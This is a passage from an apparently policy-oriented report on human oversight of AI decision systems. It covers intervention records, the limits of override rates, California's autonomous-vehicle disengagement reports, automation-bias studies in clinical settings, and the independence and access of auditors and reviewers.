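| Input data, as they were at the time | Lets investigators rerun the case and find faulty readings |
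| Output, as displayed | Shows what the person had to work with |
| Action | Separates rejecting an output from changing or postponing it |
| Reason | Helps to find the cause, especially when many people give the same one |
| Role of the person, with the name stored separately | Shows who needs training or a different display |
| Outcome | Helps reviewers judge whether the intervention was right |

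The software can fill in most of these fields. It should copy the input data instead of linking to the patient's file, because a laboratory may correct a result the next day and erase the error that caused the system's faulty output. Hospital databases can supply the outcome later, so the nurse only has to enter the action and the reason.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for checking whether an organisation complies with the AI Act, checks logs for the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and risk flags. It also flags logs that aren't linked to the system version. This is stricter than Article 12. Even so, a hospital that stored only these fields would know which nurse received an alert, but not what she did about it or why.

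For systems that draft text, the record should also show how much the person changed. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and AI, stores the original, the changes and the final version, along with a flag showing whether the reviewer improved the wording of the same decision or substituted a different one. The flag would distinguish a radiologist's edit that only shortens a draft report from one that changes "no fracture" to "fracture", which corrects an error that could harm the patient.

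A suspension needs its own record of who ordered it and why, when each ward switched to manual scoring, what the investigation found, and who approved the restart.

### Reasons, privacy and retention

People under time pressure give poor reasons for overriding alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where staff could choose a reason from a menu or type their own. They selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so about four overrides in five had no useful explanation. Staff typed a comment for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those comments were meaningless characters, such as "CCCC".

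A menu works better if its options describe the situation. For the hospital alert, five would probably be enough: already being treated, wrong reading, normal for this patient, examined and no concern, and no time to answer. Without the last option, staff who have no time but must give a reason before they can continue will pick one at random. Choosing an option takes perhaps five seconds, or about 75 minutes a month for 900 dismissed alerts. The hospital can ask for a fuller account after the shift, but only for a sample of cases and those in which the patient came to harm. It should store this account separately, with its own timestamp, because people explain their decisions differently once they know the outcome.

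Staff will be more willing to write comments if somebody acts on them. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarise such comments so that a hospital can improve its alerts. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that seem strange, which staff can use when they don't have time to describe the problem.

These records contain patients' health data and show how each employee works. If managers use them to rank nurses by how often they overrule the system, nurses will learn to click whatever keeps their figures normal. The hospital should use roles instead of names in its statistics and let only incident investigators connect a record to a person. It should tell staff about this rule before the system launches.

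The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, which is too short for a yearly bias audit. The fictional hospital could keep full records for two years and tables of counts for as long as it uses the system. After any serious incident, it should stop deleting related records, because an investigation or a lawsuit may start much later.

### What an override rate can hide

Managers like to track the override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, because software can count it automatically. In the fictional hospital, staff dismiss 900 of the 1,350 monthly alerts, or 67%. That figure is consistent with very different standards of care:

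| | Good judgement | Poor judgement |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms dismissed | 850 | 600 |
| Real cases dismissed | 50 | 300 |
| Real cases acted on | 350 | 100 |
| False alarms acted on | 100 | 350 |
| Override rate | 67% | 67% |

In the second hospital, nurses reject two-thirds of the false alarms and three-quarters of the real ones, which is slightly worse than dismissing alerts at random.

An override also doesn't always mean disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The hospital would have to check whether they did so before it could tell if the alert had helped.

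Other overrides point to a design fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a new patient's home medicines. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished. The doctor could do nothing about it at that point, so retraining doctors to obey it would be a mistake.

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides fall from 67% to 50%, the alert may have become more accurate, or nurses may have stopped checking it. Researchers have studied the second risk directly in experiments on automation bias. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies of medication alerts and assessed separately how often clinicians overrode them and whether they were right to.

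### Checking dismissed alerts and missed cases

The hospital can have two clinicians review a random sample of 100 dismissed alerts each month to check whether the dismissals were sound. The reviewers should first see only what the nurse could have known and judge whether dismissing the alert was reasonable, then look at what happened to the patient. At ten minutes a case, this takes each reviewer about 17 hours a month.

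A sample of this size easily distinguishes the two hospitals in the table. If doctors' judgement is good, the sample would contain about six real cases, which implies 25 to 110 among all 900 dismissals. If their judgement is poor, it would contain about 33, which implies 220 to 385. Doctors should also review every dismissal after which the patient deteriorated, since these cases are most likely to reveal a dangerous habit. They must keep these cases out of the random sample's figures, or dismissals will look worse than they are.

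Outcomes alone can mislead here too. If a nurse dismisses an alert because she has already called a doctor, and the patient recovers because of that call, the records will look as if she correctly dismissed a false alarm, when the alert was right but late. The "already being treated" option on the menu identifies these cases.

Patients whom the system missed but staff caught are harder to count. There is no alert to dismiss, so staff aren't prompted to record anything. If the nurse gets help in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and will then be counted among those the system correctly left unflagged. The hospital should therefore start from staff requests for help. Each month it can list all urgent calls to doctors about patients who had no alert in the previous 12 hours, and have a clinician decide which were in real danger.

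Suppose there are 60 such catches a month in the first year and 30 in the second, while the system and the mix of patients stay the same. Nurses have probably begun to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. The override rate would not show this, because it covers only patients who had alerts.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as occasions when the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For each one, the company had to state the type of road, whether a driver was present, who started the disengagement and, in plain language, what caused it. It also had to report each car's monthly mileage, which made it possible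 to calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) announced the reports for the year to November 2025, which covered more than 9 million test miles. The department warned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One company may test on quiet suburban streets and another in city traffic. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will also report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, so publishing the rate can penalise cautious companies. The rule didn't require companies to report the software version or estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. It also exempted commercial services, although Waymo alone was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025.

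California's DMV abolished disengagement reports in new regulations announced on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. During testing, they must also report hard braking on faster roads.

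Most of these events are easier to define than a disengagement, and several of the duties also apply to commercial services. But the new rules may miss some useful warnings. If every component is working and the car still starts to pull out in front of a cyclist, the test driver's intervention may not count as a response to a system failure. A better rule would have kept such cases and required the company to replay each one in simulation to estimate whether the car would have hit anyone.

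## How often do people catch the system's errors?

An override procedure rests on an assumption about the person who may use it. Written out as an argument, the assumption has four premises:

1. The decision-maker can notice that an output is wrong.
2. She has time to act.
3. She is willing to act.
4. She rejects wrong outputs more often than right ones.

Lawmakers and managers conclude that a human reviewer makes the system safer. The fourth premise gets the least attention, but the conclusion fails without it, even if the other three are true. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer can reverse any decision. She removes an error each time she reverses a wrong decision and adds one each time she reverses a right one.

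| Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 20% | 20% | 20 | 180 | 260 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer's rejections have nothing to do with whether the system is right, and she more than doubles the errors. In the middle row, she rejects wrong outputs six times as often as right ones and still does harm, so the fourth premise is too weak as it stands. Review reduces errors only if

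share of wrong outputs rejected / share of right outputs rejected > number of right outputs / number of wrong outputs

The right-hand side is 9 in this example. If the developer improves the system until it makes 20 errors in 1,000, the right-hand side rises to 49, so a reviewer has to be more selective as the system improves.

This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A hospital should give a missed emergency more weight than an unnecessary bedside visit.

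### Noticing a wrong output

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Most experiments study errors of commission, because researchers can easily plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it.

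In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

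Even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But these figures compare the radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without an AI's marks. On some scans, the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both experiments suggest that experience protects people to some extent. Hospitals that buy AI to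 support less experienced staff may therefore be giving it to the people least likely to catch its errors.

Training people to be critical of AI does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those who received flawed advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three sound pieces of advice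 helped both groups equally, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

People's trust in a faulty system can distort the results they see, so they may not notice its errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, so they would have seen about 65% of the first group recover and only 48% of the second. This seemed to confirm the labels, and the physicians rated the drug as clearly more effective in the first group. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians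 failed to realise this.

Other trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of a model's responses, though this figure may leave out errors they overlooked. The trial found that cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified such details, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall. They could check a response against the patient's test results, for instance when the model described a feature of the heart that was not in the scan report.

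*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in routine care. A statistical classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had received the chatbot's report from notes by those who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result could also be the same if physicians had ignored the report.

There is less evidence on errors of omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. In the fictional hospital, 100 patients deteriorate each month without an alert, and the power to override can't help them unless a nurse notices the decline.

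### Having time to check

The fictional hospital group's nurses receive about 45 alerts a day, of which 13 are correct. If each bedside check takes five minutes, checking them all takes less than four hours of nursing time a day. If a manager lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% and specificity falls from 90% to 70%, the nurses receive 110 alerts a day. There are then more than six false alerts for every correct one, and checking them all takes about nine hours.

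Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less often, or less carefully, when false alarms are frequent. It can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive system. In the previous section's example of good judgement, nurses acted on 350 of the 400 correct alerts each month. The lower threshold produces 450 correct alerts, but if tired nurses act on only 70% of them, they reach 315 patients, fewer than before. How a system presents its alerts also matters. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that some doctors found a polyp detector's sound signal especially disturbing but did not mind the box it drew on the screen, although false markings could be exhausting.

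In some operations, even a patient operator has too little time to catch an error. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew fired, killing both airmen. The British military inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The crew could have held fire, but they had little chance of discovering the error in that time.

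The volume of data can have the same effect. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says that keeping a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". She argues that if a model draws on thousands of data points, nobody can sift through them to tell whether its output is wrong. Her argument is strongest when the reviewer would have to repeat the model's analysis. A nurse can check the patient instead. An analyst whose software marks possible military vehicles in drone footage can sometimes check the marked object, but at 600 marks an hour she would have six seconds for each.

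Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring, which is a problem when errors are far apart. A grid operator who has seen six months of good recommendations may not be checking carefully when a bad one arrives.

### Being willing to disagree

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A likely reason is that, if the patient is harmed, the record contains a correct warning and the name of the person who dismissed it. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept outputs she doubts, and a detailed intervention record may strengthen that reason.

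Employers can unintentionally add to the pressure. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. If a radiologist has a quota of reports, investigating a doubtful output takes time but doesn't count towards the quota.

### Rejecting the right outputs

People also overrule systems that are right, and this failure can cost as much as following a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to measure both. In their study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from a language model with its sources, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to compare their final answers with the model's:

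| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |
| Total | 644 | 92 |

The physicians corrected about a third of the model's errors (31 of 92) and departed from about a tenth of its right answers (67 of 644). They made 128 errors, whereas accepting every answer would have resulted in 92. They were about three times as likely to correct an error as to depart from a right answer. Because the model was right seven times as often as it was wrong, they would have had to be more than seven times as likely for their review to reduce errors.

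The model's lead may be partly due to the questions, which came from public tests that could have been in its training data. A version of the tool based on the same family of models scored only 62% on open-ended questions about newly published cases. Physicians' judgement would probably be more useful on such cases.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a more extreme case of unused advice. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have had better answers than their own, but they either did not prompt the model well or did not adopt its answers.

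These results fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be combined. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 but trailed the better of the two by 0.23. When people were better alone, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI.

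One of the experiments shows both effects with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who can hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, also can't judge which of the AI's suggestions are good.

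The pattern is the same with newer models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have introduced some errors, but the agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring.

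These experiments mostly measured average performance on ordinary cases, so they don't show that a hospital should remove the reviewer once the AI outperforms her. A nurse who slightly lowers accuracy on most days may still be worth having if she notices when a broken data feed makes every score meaningless. An organisation therefore has to measure how well its staff detect rare, gross failures separately from how their decisions affect routine accuracy.

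### Does the skill to check survive?

People who rely on a system to spot problems may get worse at spotting them themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises and criticises the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, but used it on only some examination days. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies done without AI before its introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 done without AI afterwards.

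All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the fall, but other factors may. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway, where thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the data are also compatible with a fall to about 23%. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but it is unclear whether they kept the gain after it was removed.

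The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that has to suspend its alert, because staff must suddenly work without the system and have no time to recover their skill. Even if the loss is temporary, it would occur when patients most depend on the staff's own skill.

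### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that such policies can do harm. They allow agencies to use risky systems on condition that a person supervises them, but Green argued that the evidence shows people can't reliably do what the policies expect. In his view, the requirement therefore makes a system look acceptable while leaving most of the risk in place. He also argued that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who didn't intervene instead of on those who chose and built the system.

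This could easily happen in the fictional hospital. Suppose the alert misses most dialysis patients, and the instructions tell nurses to use their clinical judgement at all times. A dialysis patient dies after a night without an alert. Investigators find that the nurse could have called a doctor but did not, and they recommend more training for nurses. Nobody asks why the hospital bought a system that it had never tested on dialysis patients. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

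The experiments support Green's factual premise for many designs, but not all. Very experienced readers of brain scans resisted false marks, and cardiologists caught most of what a model had made up. Green's argument does not imply that hospitals should take away the nurse's right to overrule the system. Doing so would leave her unable to act on the errors she does notice. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should show that the use is appropriate and that people can perform the planned oversight, and the public should have a say in the decision.

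Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, but it does not expressly require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. A developer could provide a clear display, a stop button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether users detect 20% of errors or 80%.

### Better displays and explanations

Defenders of human oversight reply that people miss errors because designers give them too little help. The most common proposal is to show people explanations of the system's predictions, and the results are mixed. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states, who judged from written cases and X-rays whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some cases, the researchers showed predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of the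 clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, a gain that could be due to chance. They helped this little even though they showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

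Explanations in words may work better than highlighted images. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians corrected more of a model's errors when it gave the reasoning behind a diagnosis. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone, which may account for the difference. A doctor can check a chain of reasoning against the patient's file, but she has to work out for herself what a highlighted patch on an X-ray means.

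Explanations can also make reviewers less likely to catch errors. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians judged whether the model's sources supported its answer. When the model was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 where a source seemed to support the wrong answer. A convincing but irrelevant citation is therefore worse than none, and developers should test whether their systems' citations support the answers.

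A warning about the particular case has had a clearer effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice on three contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, supplied by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

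The result is promising, but other models may recognise planted errors more easily than real ones. The models behind the traffic light, like automated graders, may also miss the same errors as ChatGPT, so the hospital would have to validate them too.

### Judging first, planted errors and workload limits

Another proposal is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered first, but still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers after seeing a wrong one from the model. They also kept many wrong answers that the model could have corrected. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested AI as a first and as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved diagnosis, but people working with the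 AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output takes time, so it suits some tasks better than others. A radiologist who reads every scan before opening the AI's report loses most of the time the AI could save. A nurse can do it more quickly, by entering "worried" or "not worried" with her routine observations before the screen shows the score. The hospital would also learn how often nurses worry about patients the system does not flag.

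An organisation can measure how well its staff catch the system's mistakes by planting errors. Airport security services already project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A hospital could mix fictional patients with wrong scores into a training session, or insert wrong draft reports into a radiologist's queue and intercept them before they reach a patient's file. With 100 planted errors, it would know the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It should never suppress a real alert as a test, and it should reveal each planted error as soon as the person has responded, so that staff don't start to dismiss real emergencies as exercises. The medical trials used planted errors to measure physicians' performance over a few cases, and did not test whether regular planting keeps people alert for months.

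AI trials provide little direct evidence for workload limits, but a hospital could set its own by planting errors and measuring how many staff catch at different workloads. Suppose radiologists catch 80% of planted errors when they review six draft reports an hour and 50% when they review twelve. If one draft in ten contains an error, the faster pace leaves five errors in every 100 finished reports instead of two. The manager can then decide whether the time saved is worth three more errors per 100 reports, which is a better basis for a quota than how many reports staff can physically get through.

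### Oversight of the whole system

The remaining reply accepts that one person checking one output will often miss errors, and gives part of the work to others. Gaube and colleagues describe two layers of oversight above the person who corrects single outputs in real time. At the system level, specialists look for patterns across many cases and change the model, the task or the staffing. At the compliance level, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A nurse could work for years without noticing that the alert catches 70% of cases in one group and 80% in another, whereas a bias audit can find the gap in months. But these two layers act on accumulated evidence, so they mostly protect later patients.

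System-level oversight can also change how people and AI divide the work. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening offers stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to screening in which AI scored each mammogram and helped decide whether one radiologist or two should read it. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with double reading, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that were missed at screening and appeared before the next round were no more common with AI support. The trial compared the combined performance of radiologists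 and AI with standard practice, but did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors.

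## Who should review the system, and how independent must they be?

The specialists and compliance officers who oversee a whole system usually work for the organisation that built or bought it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show the danger of this arrangement. In both, flight-control software that contained no learned model pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who reviewed the aircraft on its behalf. They had the expertise to recognise the fault, but Boeing managed and paid them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. A congressional inquiry found that some of these reviewers had known about a test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly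 in a simulator, and found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems and software, divides independence into three kinds:

- **Technical independence** means that the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system is supposed to solve it.
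- **Managerial independence** means that they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and can report what they find without anyone's prior approval.
- **Financial independence** means that the developer does not control their budget, and so cannot end an awkward review by cutting off the money.

A reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack the others. Suppose a member of the fictional hospital group's quality department reviews the deterioration alert. She had no part in building it, but if the project's manager decides which wards she visits, she may never see the dialysis ward. An outside firm could insist on seeing every ward and still soften its report because it wants next year's contract.

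| Reviewer | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Yes | Partly, under the same chief executive | No |
| Hired auditor | Yes, unless it helped design the system or its controls | Partly, because the client agrees the scope | No |
| Accredited certifier | Yes | Mostly, because a standard governs its work | No, the client pays |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though some charge the industry fees |
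| Accident investigator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside researcher | Yes | Yes | Depends on who funds the research |

These ratings describe the usual arrangement, and the terms of a contract can raise or lower them. US federal agencies must use an internal reviewer for high-impact AI, but that reviewer is guaranteed only technical independence. The EU AI Act doesn't require even technical independence when developers assess their own systems.

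### What each reviewer can see and force

The most independent reviewers often have the least access to the system. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams can typically inspect the model and its training data, hired auditors get partial access under agreed conditions, and outside researchers can usually only enter inputs and observe outputs. No single group sees everything, since users and researchers also notice failures that never appear in a developer's controlled tests.

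| Reviewer | What it can usually see | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Almost everything | A delay, if its head has that authority and nobody overrules it |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing, but it can refuse to give a favourable opinion |
| Accredited certifier | Procedures, records and staff within the agreed scope | The loss of a certificate |
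| Regulator | The developer's application, and its premises and records during inspections | Changes, recalls or fines, depending on the law |
| Accident investigator | Logs, equipment and witnesses from every organisation involved | The handover of evidence, but usually not changes |
| Outside researcher | Inputs and outputs, or the records of a cooperating hospital | Nothing, but it can publish |

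Publishing findings can be powerful even when reviewers cannot order changes, as with the researchers who showed that Epic's sepsis model performed poorly at Michigan. They worked at a hospital that used the model, so they had the patient records they needed and did not depend on Epic's figures.

Accident investigators see more of a system than other reviewers do, but only after someone has been hurt. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crossing. The NTSB also criticised Uber's own assessment of safety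 risks. An outside reviewer could have found the design flaw before the crash by asking how the software handled people in the middle of the road, or by pulling a dummy across a test track. Few countries have an equivalent investigator for hospitals.

### What a reviewer examines

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test from an audit. A test shows how the system behaved under particular conditions, whereas an audit has to judge whether all the evidence together is enough to support a stated claim, and where that support ends. For the hospital alert, a reviewer would need six kinds of evidence:

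| Evidence | What the reviewer would ask |
|---|---|
| The safety claim and the argument for it | Is an alert one hour before deterioration early enough for staff to help? |
| Raw test data | Do the records produce the published 80%, and which patients did the developer leave out? |
| Monitoring results | How often did a result cross a limit, and how long did staff take to respond? |
| Intervention records | Do nurses on one ward keep giving the same reason for dismissing alerts? |
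| Incidents | Had the system raised an alert before each unexpected death? |
| The system itself | What score does it give to cases that the reviewer has written? |

Reviewers should examine the argument for a system as closely as the figures. A reviewer who only repeated the accuracy tests on the program that used predicted costs to choose patients for extra care would have passed it, because the fault was in the assumption that patients who will cost more need more care.

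Owotogbe and colleagues describe three levels of access. Black-box access lets reviewers query the system, and white-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal numbers. Outside-the-box access lets them see code, documents, data and the developer's test results. For a hospital alert, the documents will often be more useful than the internal numbers, because the numbers can't show whether the developer tested six versions and published only the best result.

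One study combined 74 publications with a survey of 128 practitioners to produce 44 requirements for audits of robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. The practitioners agreed with most of the proposed requirements and added one about components that outsiders control, such as a general-purpose model whose supplier may update it. Nobody has yet shown that audits built on these requirements find more faults.

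### Checking procedures and re-running tests

A reviewer can check whether an organisation has sound procedures and follows them, which can reveal problems that no accuracy test would show, such as nobody having the authority to suspend the alert at night. A reviewer can also repeat the tests and compare the results, and may find that a properly documented system does not work.

Suppose the developer claims 80% sensitivity. A reviewer picks 100 deteriorating patients at random from the hospital's silent run, feeds their data into the system and finds that it flags 70. If the claim were true for this hospital, a result that low would occur only about 1% of the time. The reviewer must draw the sample herself, because a hospital that chooses the records can leave out the difficult ones.

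A European medical device case shows what inspections of procedures can miss. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body of the kind that will also assess medical AI, was responsible for checking PIP's quality system. According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. French government inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples.

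Running the version of the software that hospitals use is the equivalent of testing an implant. A reviewer who tests a copy supplied for the review can't be sure that it matches the version in use.

Recent research tries to combine both kinds of check. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction from accounting. They use "audit" for an examination of results, usually after launch, and "assurance" for one that also covers how people produced those results and can begin during development. Their method has four parts:

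1. A table of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life.
2. Interview questions for each group, including users and the people affected.
3. A rubric that compares the work and its results with good practice.
4. A template for a report that recommends improvements.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The researchers found early signs that the method was usable and could find problems specific to each system. However, they applied their own method, neither tool was safety-critical, and they did not test whether better procedures lead to better results. They also count anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system as a "third party", so a colleague from another department could qualify with no managerial or financial independence.

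### What a management-system certificate shows

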